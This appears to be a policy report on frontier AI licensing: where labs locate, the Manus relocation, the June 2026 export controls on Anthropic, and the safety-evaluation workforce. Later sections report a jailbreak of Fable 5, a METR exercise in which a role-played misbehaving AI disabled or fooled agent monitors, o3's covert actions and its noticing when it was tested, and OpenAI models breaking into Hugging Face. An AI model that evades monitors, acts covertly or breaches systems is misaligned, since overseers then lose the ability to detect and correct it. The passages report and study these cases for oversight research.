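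OpenAI and Anthropic started in San Francisco largely because their founders were already there. OpenAI's first employees worked in the San Francisco apartment of Greg Brockman, one of its founders. Anthropic's founders had all worked at OpenAI.

Mistral's three founders came from the Paris offices of DeepMind and Meta. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, says that AI talent is "abundant in Europe" but that American companies started earlier and reinvest their European earnings in the United States, according to Telos' *AI and the Paris–London rivalry* (2026).

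AMI Labs had a more open choice of location, because its best-known founder, the French scientist Yann LeCun, had been working for Meta in New York. Capacity's *Ex-DeepMind researcher launches AI startup, targeting $1bn funding in London* (2026) describes the company's goal as AI that learns how the physical world works from video and spatial data. LeCun has said that Silicon Valley is too focused on generative models for this kind of work, and that many governments and companies want a leading AI supplier that is neither American nor Chinese.

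None of these reasons concerns regulation. Founders tend to praise the city they chose, so their explanations may be partly public relations, but their work histories support what they say.

OpenAI considered leaving California in 2025, though not because of AI safety rules. The Wall Street Journal reported that executives had discussed it in case the state blocked the company's plan to reorganize its business, but OpenAI denied that it planned to leave. The next month California's attorney general let the reorganization go ahead and announced that OpenAI had committed to stay. A lab can evidently get something from a government by agreeing to stay, which gives it a reason to raise the possibility of leaving.

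### What draws a lab to a city

Talent best explains where these labs set up. A founder who stays put can hire former colleagues without asking them to move. Four of the six cofounders Ineffable had added by September 2026 had worked with its founder, David Silver, at Google DeepMind. A fifth had led research at InstaDeep, another London company.

Several AI labs, including Mistral and Sakana AI, have founders who had worked in offices that large American companies opened abroad to hire local scientists. Sakana AI was started in Tokyo in 2023, and its founders included two researchers from Google's office there.

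Capital has crossed borders more readily than founders have. American firms led the first funding rounds of both Mistral and Ineffable, and neither lab had to move. Ineffable's $1.1 billion round was the largest of its kind in Europe. But where local capital is limited, a second or third lab can be hard to fund. Telos reports that Britain attracted $13.8 billion of venture capital for AI in 2025, about 5 percent of the world total, while the 27 EU countries together attracted $15.8 billion. Mistral's €1.7 billion round was about 23 percent of what French technology companies raised that year.

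The location of computing centers depends more on access to electricity than on access to scientists. France gets most of its power from nuclear plants and can quickly connect data centers that need 500 to 1,400 megawatts. In February 2025 President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private commitments to AI infrastructure in France, and the Japanese group SoftBank has since promised €75 billion for data centers. Ireland began attracting data centers earlier, but they now use 22 percent of its electricity and threaten the stability of its grid.

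Telos expects British AI companies to need a lot of computing power and suggests that French data centers could supply it. Training runs in those data centers would fall outside a British license that covers only training done in Britain.

Customers seldom determine where a lab sets up, because it can sell to them over the internet. The exception is customers who care about the supplier's nationality. Mensch argues that a country relying on AI produced elsewhere depends on others for a growing share of its productivity. A Paris headquarters is therefore part of what Mistral and AMI Labs sell.

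The influence of regulation is the hardest to judge. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic chose their cities before any government regulated frontier models. Mistral opened in Paris while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, and AMI Labs opened there after the Act's duties for model developers had begun. The two Paris openings show that the Act did not keep every founder away, but they show little else, because a lab in London that wants European customers has the same duties under the Act as one in Paris.

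A home government can also help a lab change the rules. In late 2023, after lobbying by Mistral, France joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for general-purpose models. The rules passed anyway, but a lab in San Francisco would have found it harder to win that support.

Most of the broader data on researchers' moves predate the regulation of frontier models. MacroPolo, an American think tank, tracked researchers who published at NeurIPS, the main AI research conference. In 2022, 42 percent of the leading researchers worked outside their home country, down from 55 percent in 2019. The National Foundation for American Policy, another think tank, found in 2023 that 28 of 43 leading American AI companies had at least one immigrant founder.

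Many of those founders had come to the United States as students, years before they started a company. Requiring a license to release models would probably have had little effect on their decision to come. Visa rules, or an order that cuts foreigners off from a lab's models, could affect such decisions much more.

### London's new offices

London is growing quickly as a center for AI, mainly because American companies are adding staff there. According to The Next Web's *US AI giants are colonising London*, AI companies signed leases for 130,000 square feet of London office space in 2024 and 211,000 in 2025. In the first four months of 2026 they signed for 565,000, enough for more than 5,000 people at about 100 square feet each, and were negotiating for another 288,000.

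Anthropic took London office space for 800 people, about four times its staff there at the time. OpenAI opened its first permanent British office, and Google is moving teams into a new building at King's Cross. Companies lease the space they expect to need, so some of it could stay empty for years.

The American labs opened these offices while keeping their headquarters at home. The Next Web attributes the expansion to talent and access to finance. Its main source on talent works for a property developer, British Land, and has an interest in the boom, but the locations fit the explanation, since Anthropic's new office is in the same district as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The lack of a British equivalent to the EU's AI Act may also attract labs, but the leasing figures can't separate that effect from the supply of engineers.

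The expansion makes entry harder for British start-ups. Dan Hyde, who runs a London recruitment firm, says it is making top engineers harder to hire. If competition raised pay by $100,000 for each of 50 engineers, a start-up would pay $5 million more every year, half the compliance cost in the earlier invented example.

The British government has encouraged the growth. City AM's *UK eyes London expansion for Anthropic after US defence clash* reports that in the spring of 2026 officials prepared proposals for Anthropic, including a larger London office and a second stock market listing. They hoped to benefit from its dispute with the Pentagon. The leasing boom began well before the June directive, so the directive cannot have caused it.

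### Manus leaves Beijing

Manus is the best-documented case of an AI company that changed countries. It makes an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks, using other developers' models, so it is not a frontier lab. Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots* traces its history. Engineers at a Beijing company founded in 2022 developed the early version, and a related company registered in Singapore in about 2023. The agent appeared in March 2025, and soon afterward Benchmark, an American venture capital firm, led a $75 million investment.

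In July 2025 Manus, which had about 120 employees in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore. *China's Viral AI Agent Startup Manus Relocates to Singapore* (Zhang, 2025) reports that more than 40 core technical staff moved and that the company laid off many of the others. *The Manus Case and Cross-border Tech Control* (Yan, 2026) says instead that the team in China shrank to 40. By December the company had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco, and said its annual recurring revenue had passed $100 million.

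The company said it was adjusting its teams to become more efficient, according to TechNode's *Manus trims China team, relocates core staff to Singapore headquarters* (2025). Outside observers offered other reasons, most of them connected with American rules:

- **Investment.** Since January 2025 the US Treasury has restricted American investment in some Chinese AI companies. Semafor's *Singapore-washing isn’t over. Manus may have just done it wrong* (2026) reports that Manus moved almost immediately after the Treasury asked about Benchmark's money.
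- **Chips.** Gordon (2026), in *China’s decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal*, suggests that a Singaporean company could more easily get advanced processors covered by American export controls.
- **Customers.** Caixin Global's *Chinese AI Startups Look Overseas to Cash In on More Mature Markets* (2025) places Manus among a growing number of Chinese start-ups that were looking for buyers abroad.

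Access to models probably mattered as well, since Manus ran partly on Anthropic's Claude, which Anthropic does not offer in mainland China.

China's clearance requirement explains less of Manus's move. In March 2025 the Beijing city government announced that Monica, an earlier assistant from the same company, had completed the registration for generative AI applications, so the company could evidently get through the process. After the move, Manus stopped serving users in China instead of trying to reach them from abroad.

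### Why Singapore did not protect the sale

In December 2025, Meta announced it was buying Manus, reportedly for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. China's commerce ministry began examining the deal in January. On April 27, 2026, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, ordered the parties to cancel it (Xinhua, *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal*, 2026). O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026) calls it the first completed deal China has unwound under its security review of foreign investment.

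The buyer was American and the company it bought was Singaporean. China could still stop the sale for several reasons:

1. The security review covers investment in China that a foreigner makes "directly or indirectly", including through a company abroad.
2. The order referred to the Manus "project" and did not name a company. Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, explains that Chinese regulators look at where the core technology, staff and data came from, whatever the place of registration.
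3. The regulators can order the parties to reverse a finished deal, and the law allows no appeal.
4. China had ways to enforce the order. The two founders had gone to Beijing for questioning in March. Press reports say that officials barred them from leaving, although Chambers notes that the Wall Street Journal described this as guidance, not a formal ban. Meta also earns billions of dollars a year from advertising revenue in China.

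The security review is formally place-based, since it covers investment in China. The order applied it as an origin-based rule to a business that had already left the country. The decision was one sentence long and gave no reasons, so the legal argument for it is a reconstruction by lawyers.

The fourth reason may have mattered most. A company whose founders never returned to China, and whose buyer earned nothing there, might have ignored the order. By the same logic, the American government can easily enforce an origin-based rule on Anthropic, whose staff, computers and shareholders are mostly in the United States.

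It is less clear that the move itself broke any rule. Semafor reports that Beijing had apparently approved it, while Yan refers to allegations that Manus transferred intellectual property to Singapore without proper approval. China allowed the company to operate from Singapore for about six months and began its inquiry only after the sale to Meta. A founder could reasonably conclude that companies can still move to Singapore if they do not sell to a large American company.

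Several earlier investors in Manus, including China's Tencent, bought the company back from Meta for $2 billion, according to Caixin Global's *Manus Cuts Ties With Meta as Tencent Emerges as Top Backer* (2026). Benchmark did not take part. Tencent took over Benchmark's former stake and became the largest shareholder, a position an American investor held when Manus left Beijing. TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026) reports that the original founders run the company again.

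Moonshot AI, StepFun and the self-driving company DeepRoute.ai were considering whether to dismantle their overseas holding companies, The Information reported, according to Semafor. Singapore still appeals to such firms because it is legally predictable, English-speaking and acceptable to both Asian and Western investors, as Kam (2026) argues in *Global China, China-Shedding and Southeast Asia’s Regulatory Challenge*.

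Gordon expects some Chinese founders to start their companies abroad. An origin-based rule can therefore keep existing companies in a country while giving future founders a reason to leave before they build anything. Start-ups that never open in China would be hard to count, so the order's harm to China may go unnoticed.

### Since the shutdown of June 2026

No frontier lab has announced a move out of the United States in response to June 2026, when export controls took two Anthropic models offline and OpenAI delayed a third model. Smaller companies may have left without attracting attention. Of the seven companies whose choices this evidence covers in detail, only Manus changed countries, and it did not move because of a license requirement. Any conclusion about licensing and relocation therefore rests on very few cases.

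On June 28, Austria released a letter asking the EU to consider hosting Anthropic, according to Reuters' *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access*. The Decoder's *EU seeks AI independence as Austria proposes luring Anthropic to Europe* reports that digital affairs official Alexander Pröll wrote in the letter that a market of 450 million people had lost access to the newest AI "overnight". Pröll conceded that people would doubt Europe could host the company, according to The Next Web's *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe* (2026).

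Such invitations had begun before June. DW reported in March that Matthias Mieves, a German Social Democrat, wanted Europe to take Anthropic in, and the British proposals followed in the spring. Both responded to the Pentagon dispute. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) quotes Kam's warning that a sweeping directive "risks pushing innovation offshore". The Garrison Center's opinion column *If the US Government Won’t Respect Freedom of Speech* urged AI companies to leave. None of this shows that a lab intended to leave.

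Moving would also have done little to free Anthropic from an origin-based rule. To run the two models from Europe, the company would have had to transfer their weights out of the United States, and the Commerce Department could have required a license for that too.

The controls lasted 18 days, too short to plan a move. Even BASF had needed several months to choose its American site. Anthropic negotiated with the government rather than moving.

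Ineffable announced its partnership with Google Cloud in July, just after the shutdown, so at least one foreign lab was still willing to depend on an American supplier. However, the two companies may have agreed on most of the terms before June.

The shutdown could gradually affect where new labs open. The directive covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, as DW notes, and some of them may now prefer to work elsewhere. Even a modest shift could have this effect, because immigrants helped found most of the leading American AI companies. Job changes among foreign researchers since June would be an early sign, but no data on them have been published yet.

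Customers can switch suppliers sooner than researchers can relocate. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the cutoff had unsettled European businesses, including many of the continent's largest companies. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* argues that the sudden loss of access may finally push Europe to build its own frontier models. Mistral and AMI Labs could then gain customers and money from an American restriction even if no American researchers move to Paris.

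## Who does AI safety work, and where

AI labs, government testing bodies, independent evaluators and universities all do safety work. Licensing could shift work among them even if no lab relocated.

### Counting the people

The most detailed count, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, adds up estimates of the full-time staff at known safety organizations. It puts the 2025 total at about 1,100 people, with 600 doing technical research and 500 doing policy and other non-technical work. The same author estimated 400 people for 2022.

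The 2025 figure is probably too low because, as *Safety Research & Resources* notes, it covers only organizations that explicitly call themselves AI safety groups. The career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours estimates that "several thousand people" work on major AI risks, including researchers at large labs and universities. Much of the uncertainty comes from the labs, which do not publish regular counts. The total also depends on whether it includes people who do safety work without a safety job title, such as some engineers who protect model weights from theft.

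Labs can also shrink this work quickly. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a new team studying how to control superintelligent AI, then broke up the team the following May.

Government bodies are easier to count.

| Organization | Size | Date and basis |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, Britain | More than 100 technical staff, about £66 million a year | 2025, the institute's own figures |
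| Model evaluation unit of the EU's AI Office | 36 staff | August 2026, press report |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation, United States | Up to $10 million a year | 2024, federal budget |

Britain has the largest government AI safety team, although most leading labs are American. There is no comparable count of the labs' safety staff by country, but they are probably concentrated around San Francisco and London, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have their headquarters.

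### Government testers

Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the government's science and technology department. It tests models, studies safeguards and has a research agreement with Google DeepMind. In 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for outside research on keeping AI under human control.

The institute had early access to Anthropic's Fable 5 before the June 2026 shutdown. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) quotes Xander Davies, who leads the institute's attack testing, on what his team found. Within hours, the team had a jailbreak that drew harmful answers to single questions. After two more days of work, the jailbreak sometimes let the model carry out several steps of a malicious task.

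In October 2026 the British government announced more money for AI security, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in resources for a new biosecurity laboratory. That is about three times the institute's annual budget. The arrangement moves some of the companies' money into public research, but a government that relies on such gifts may hesitate to offend the donors.

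Chris Fall, the director of the American center, resigned in July after three months, and the head of the center's parent agency took over temporarily (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). By November the center was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) describes it as tiny, without a permanent leader, and no longer publishing its research. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), a White House office had asked the center's staff to report to it informally.

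If licensing relied on this center, its small staff would lengthen the wait for approval, and its informal reporting to the White House would make favoritism harder to rule out. In June a House committee advanced a bill to establish the center in law and authorize its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The bill would make it harder for one administration to reshape the center.

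Testers may also get less cooperation once they become regulators. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, reports that labs are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access because it regulates them. The UK's AI Security Institute can only ask for access, and labs have often agreed. A licensing body could demand access, but labs might then show it only what the law required.

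### Independent evaluators

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures how well AI models carry out long tasks and reviews labs' claims about risk. It has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office. Apollo Research, in London, specializes in testing whether models deceive the people who use or oversee them.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, who use company equipment and desks. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and with the consulting firm Accenture.

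Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some lab employees. An accountant with similar ties to a client might have to give up the audit.

The most serious problem seems to be that embedded evaluators lack authority. Dario Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors, while Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. A license could fix this by making evaluators' access a condition of releasing a model.

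### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's work this year is the best evidence of what outside review adds. In May, its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examined the part of Anthropic's February risk report on the danger that AI would automate AI research. The review found that Anthropic's argument relied heavily on a survey of 16 employees. METR's own research had shown that people answer such surveys unreliably.

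In its next report, in August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with a private version, which METR also read and in which Anthropic was less certain. Anthropic privately estimated a factor just under two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better.

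The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at 2. Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment, explains the threshold in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Anthropic crosses it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause of the increase.

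In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in November 2026, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Five days later, Anthropic wrote in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, citing its expectations for future models rather than observations of current ones. Anthropic had already warned in an earlier version of the filing that this might be imminent, so METR's review may not have caused the change.

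METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because publishing it might help other developers move faster. The public therefore still can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR's main estimate is that a combined benchmark score was rising 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable assumptions give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

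METR gained this access without a law requiring it, and the terms had improved within a few months. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of a different review of the August report, which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published in October as *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but the company made no redactions.

Labs sometimes expose their own failures too. Anthropic disclosed in its August report that its classifiers, the automatic filters that look for misuse, had an eleven-month gap affecting chemical and biological risks, according to a security blog's account, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), a writer on AI who had expected little from these reports, was impressed in *Anthropic Risk Report* by how much the company disclosed voluntarily. Outside review is most useful when a company has a reason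 to prefer one reading of the evidence, as Anthropic did when its estimate fell just short of a threshold.

### Work for outside testers

A license that required evidence of safety would create demand for people who can produce it, as drug approval did for contract research organizations. Some of that market already exists. In October 2026 Scale, an AI data company, published a test, developed with a U.S. government center, of how far models could assist with dangerous chemistry (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). Illinois will require outside audits from 2028.

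There may not be enough qualified inspectors. If each of the 30-odd developers that the EU questioned in August needed a team the size of METR's at Anthropic, the teams would need at least 180 people, equal to 30 percent of the technical researchers in the 2025 count. Some would leave other safety work to become inspectors. Consulting firms could add staff faster, but they have experience checking procedures rather than finding unfamiliar abilities in a model.

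Outside testers also need enough access to do their work. RUSI notes that the EU's code of practice calls for labs to give evaluators "appropriate access" without defining the term. A tester who can only send questions to a finished model could miss what METR learned from training records and interviews. A license that required outside tests but let labs decide how much access to give might create jobs for testers but leave them unable to find many dangers.

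Much of the recent growth in outside testing happened without a licensing requirement. Anthropic and other companies promised outside evaluation in a White House accord, and Anthropic hired evaluators before any American state required an audit. The labs may have been trying to prevent stricter rules, so the threat of licensing could have contributed to the growth.

### Work inside the labs

A rule that makes the developer responsible for safety could move safety work into the labs instead. The economic models of Tsoy and of Laufer and colleagues suggest this, and the Chinese and American drug approval systems leave most of the testing to the applicant. Labs hold the information and can offer researchers more computing power than a university can. Even METR's team now works in Anthropic's offices.

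The clearest evidence against this is xAI, whose largest models exceed the compute threshold in California's transparency law. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. The law had been in force for five months when the institute stopped collecting evidence. The law sets no minimum number of safety staff, and a company can write the required framework without hiring many people. A license that required specific tests would probably increase hiring more.

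Moving safety work into labs has a drawback even if the total amount of it grows. Lab researchers can see more, but their employer decides what they publish and can reassign them. A university researcher who joins a lab may do better work that fewer people can check.

### Foreign researchers

The June 2026 directive covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, which showed how a rule on access can exclude safety researchers. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warned companies that such controls could also apply to foreign contractors and anyone whose software sends requests to a restricted model.

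As written, the directive would also have covered British government testers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards days earlier. If such an order lasted, their organization, the best-staffed government testing body in the world, could no longer examine leading American models.

The direct harm was probably small, because the controls were brief and foreign staff could keep working on Anthropic's other models. A license that applied to the product, regardless of the nationality of the people handling it, would not cause this harm.

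Secrecy could do more lasting damage. Foreigners generally cannot get an American security clearance. The federal program already uses a classified test to decide which models it covers. If approval also came to depend on classified tests, foreign safety researchers could not design those tests or check the results. Some might move to the British institute or to Apollo, which would help safety work in London but hurt it in California.

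### Open models as research material

Researchers can examine the internal workings of an open-weight model, modify it and repeat one another's experiments without asking its developer. That makes these models especially valuable to universities. Limits on publishing weights could therefore reduce both misuse and independent safety research.

The loss would depend on how close open models are to the frontier. The British institute measured this for cyberattack skills and found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. If governments stopped all new open releases for a year while closed models kept improving at the same pace, the best model that outsiders could study freely would be 16 to 19 months behind by the end.

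Both of those models are Chinese, so an American limit on publishing weights would not remove them. American universities could still study open models, but these would increasingly be foreign, with different safeguards and training from the products most Americans use. Researchers could also keep the weights they had already downloaded.

Direct access to closed models makes up for part of the loss. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that watches the company's AI agents for severe misbehavior. Nobody could have run that test on downloaded weights. But a lab can give such access to only a few trusted people, while thousands of students can download an open model. No Western government had restricted open-weight releases by December 2026, so the effect on research remains a forecast.

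### Standards before and after the rules

The Future of Life Institute has published four editions of an index in which a panel of experts grades labs on their safety practices. The first two editions came out before the EU's duties for model developers began in August 2025 and California's law took effect in January 2026.

| Company | Late 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
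| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C | C |
| xAI | D− | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | Not graded | F | D | F |

Most of the improvement in grades came before any of the rules applied. Since July 2025, only Google DeepMind's grade has risen, and xAI's has fallen. OpenAI's decline in 2026 may mean little, because its score of 2.28 (eWEEK, *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*, 2026) is just under the 2.3 needed for a C+.

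The grades are a rough measure. The institute changed its indicators between editions, and the graders exercise judgment. They rely on public documents and a company survey, so they may miss what developers file privately with the European Commission. Mistral, the leading European lab, came last in July 2026, partly because it had not published a full safety framework, though it might have sent one to the Commission. Evidence collection for the July edition ended on June 3, two months before the Commission gained its enforcement powers.

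Companies do seem to have expanded their safety frameworks in response to the law. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller versions as American and European deadlines approached. The institute's reviewers thought these frameworks had "weak teeth", since some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who could stop a release.

The same companies, except xAI, weakened earlier promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also reports. Some made a pause depend on what their competitors did, as a racing model predicts. Transparency laws may also have given labs a reason to promise less. No evidence shows how much that motive mattered compared with competition, but a license whose standards the government sets would remove that motive.

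Testing before release has grown, mostly by voluntary agreement. The British and American government bodies were testing models in 2024. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) came out two months before California's law took effect. METR later tested GPT-5.6 before release, although no American law required OpenAI to allow this. Voluntary testing varies by lab, however, and xAI's has large gaps, according to the institute. Rules could matter most for companies like xAI.

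Incident reports cannot yet support a comparison because California's requirement is less than a year old and the state will not publish its first summary until 2027. Even then, a rise in reports could mean more accidents or more honest reporting. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it would slow development and overhaul its research and training systems after its models broke into Hugging Face in July. The accident probably influenced that decision more than any reporting duty did.

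Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the wider industry. Companies have adopted more policies and researchers have built more safety tests, but this work is not keeping pace with the spread of AI.

### Telling paperwork from protection

A lab can write a risk report without making its model safer, but the report helps if it leads someone to find a fault, delay a release or add a safeguard. A published framework, a completed form or a count of safety staff does not show whether that happened. The Future of Life Institute's grades combine credit for good documents with credit for good tests.

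Measuring how hard a safeguard is to defeat would be more informative. One measure is the time the British team needed to get around Fable 5's safeguards. If the same team attacked every new model with the same time and tools, a rise in the hours needed would show that protection was improving. Testers would have to allow for their own growing skill and for better AI tools, perhaps by attacking an older model again each time.

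Labs could test their monitoring the same way. In METR's exercise at Anthropic, a researcher played a misbehaving AI and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. Monitors that also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately, so METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to evade monitoring. Labs could repeat the exercise after a rule took effect and publish the share of attempts that monitors caught, which would show whether the rule had changed anything.

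A model may recognize a test, which makes its behavior harder to measure. In 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly, and the rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. The model also became more likely to notice that it was being tested, which explains part of the fall. Tests that look like ordinary use, along with checks on real use, would give a better estimate of how the model behaves.

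Researchers would need to compare labs a rule covers with labs it does not before crediting the rule with any improvement. California's revenue test creates these two groups, and researchers could track how both perform on the same attacks before and after the law. With so few labs, one company's change of policy could outweigh any effect of the law. Records of what each lab changed because of a required test would help, and a regulator could ask for them with every application. If a hundred required tests never changed a model, a safeguard or a release date, the regulator should suspect that the tests were adding paperwork without improving safety.
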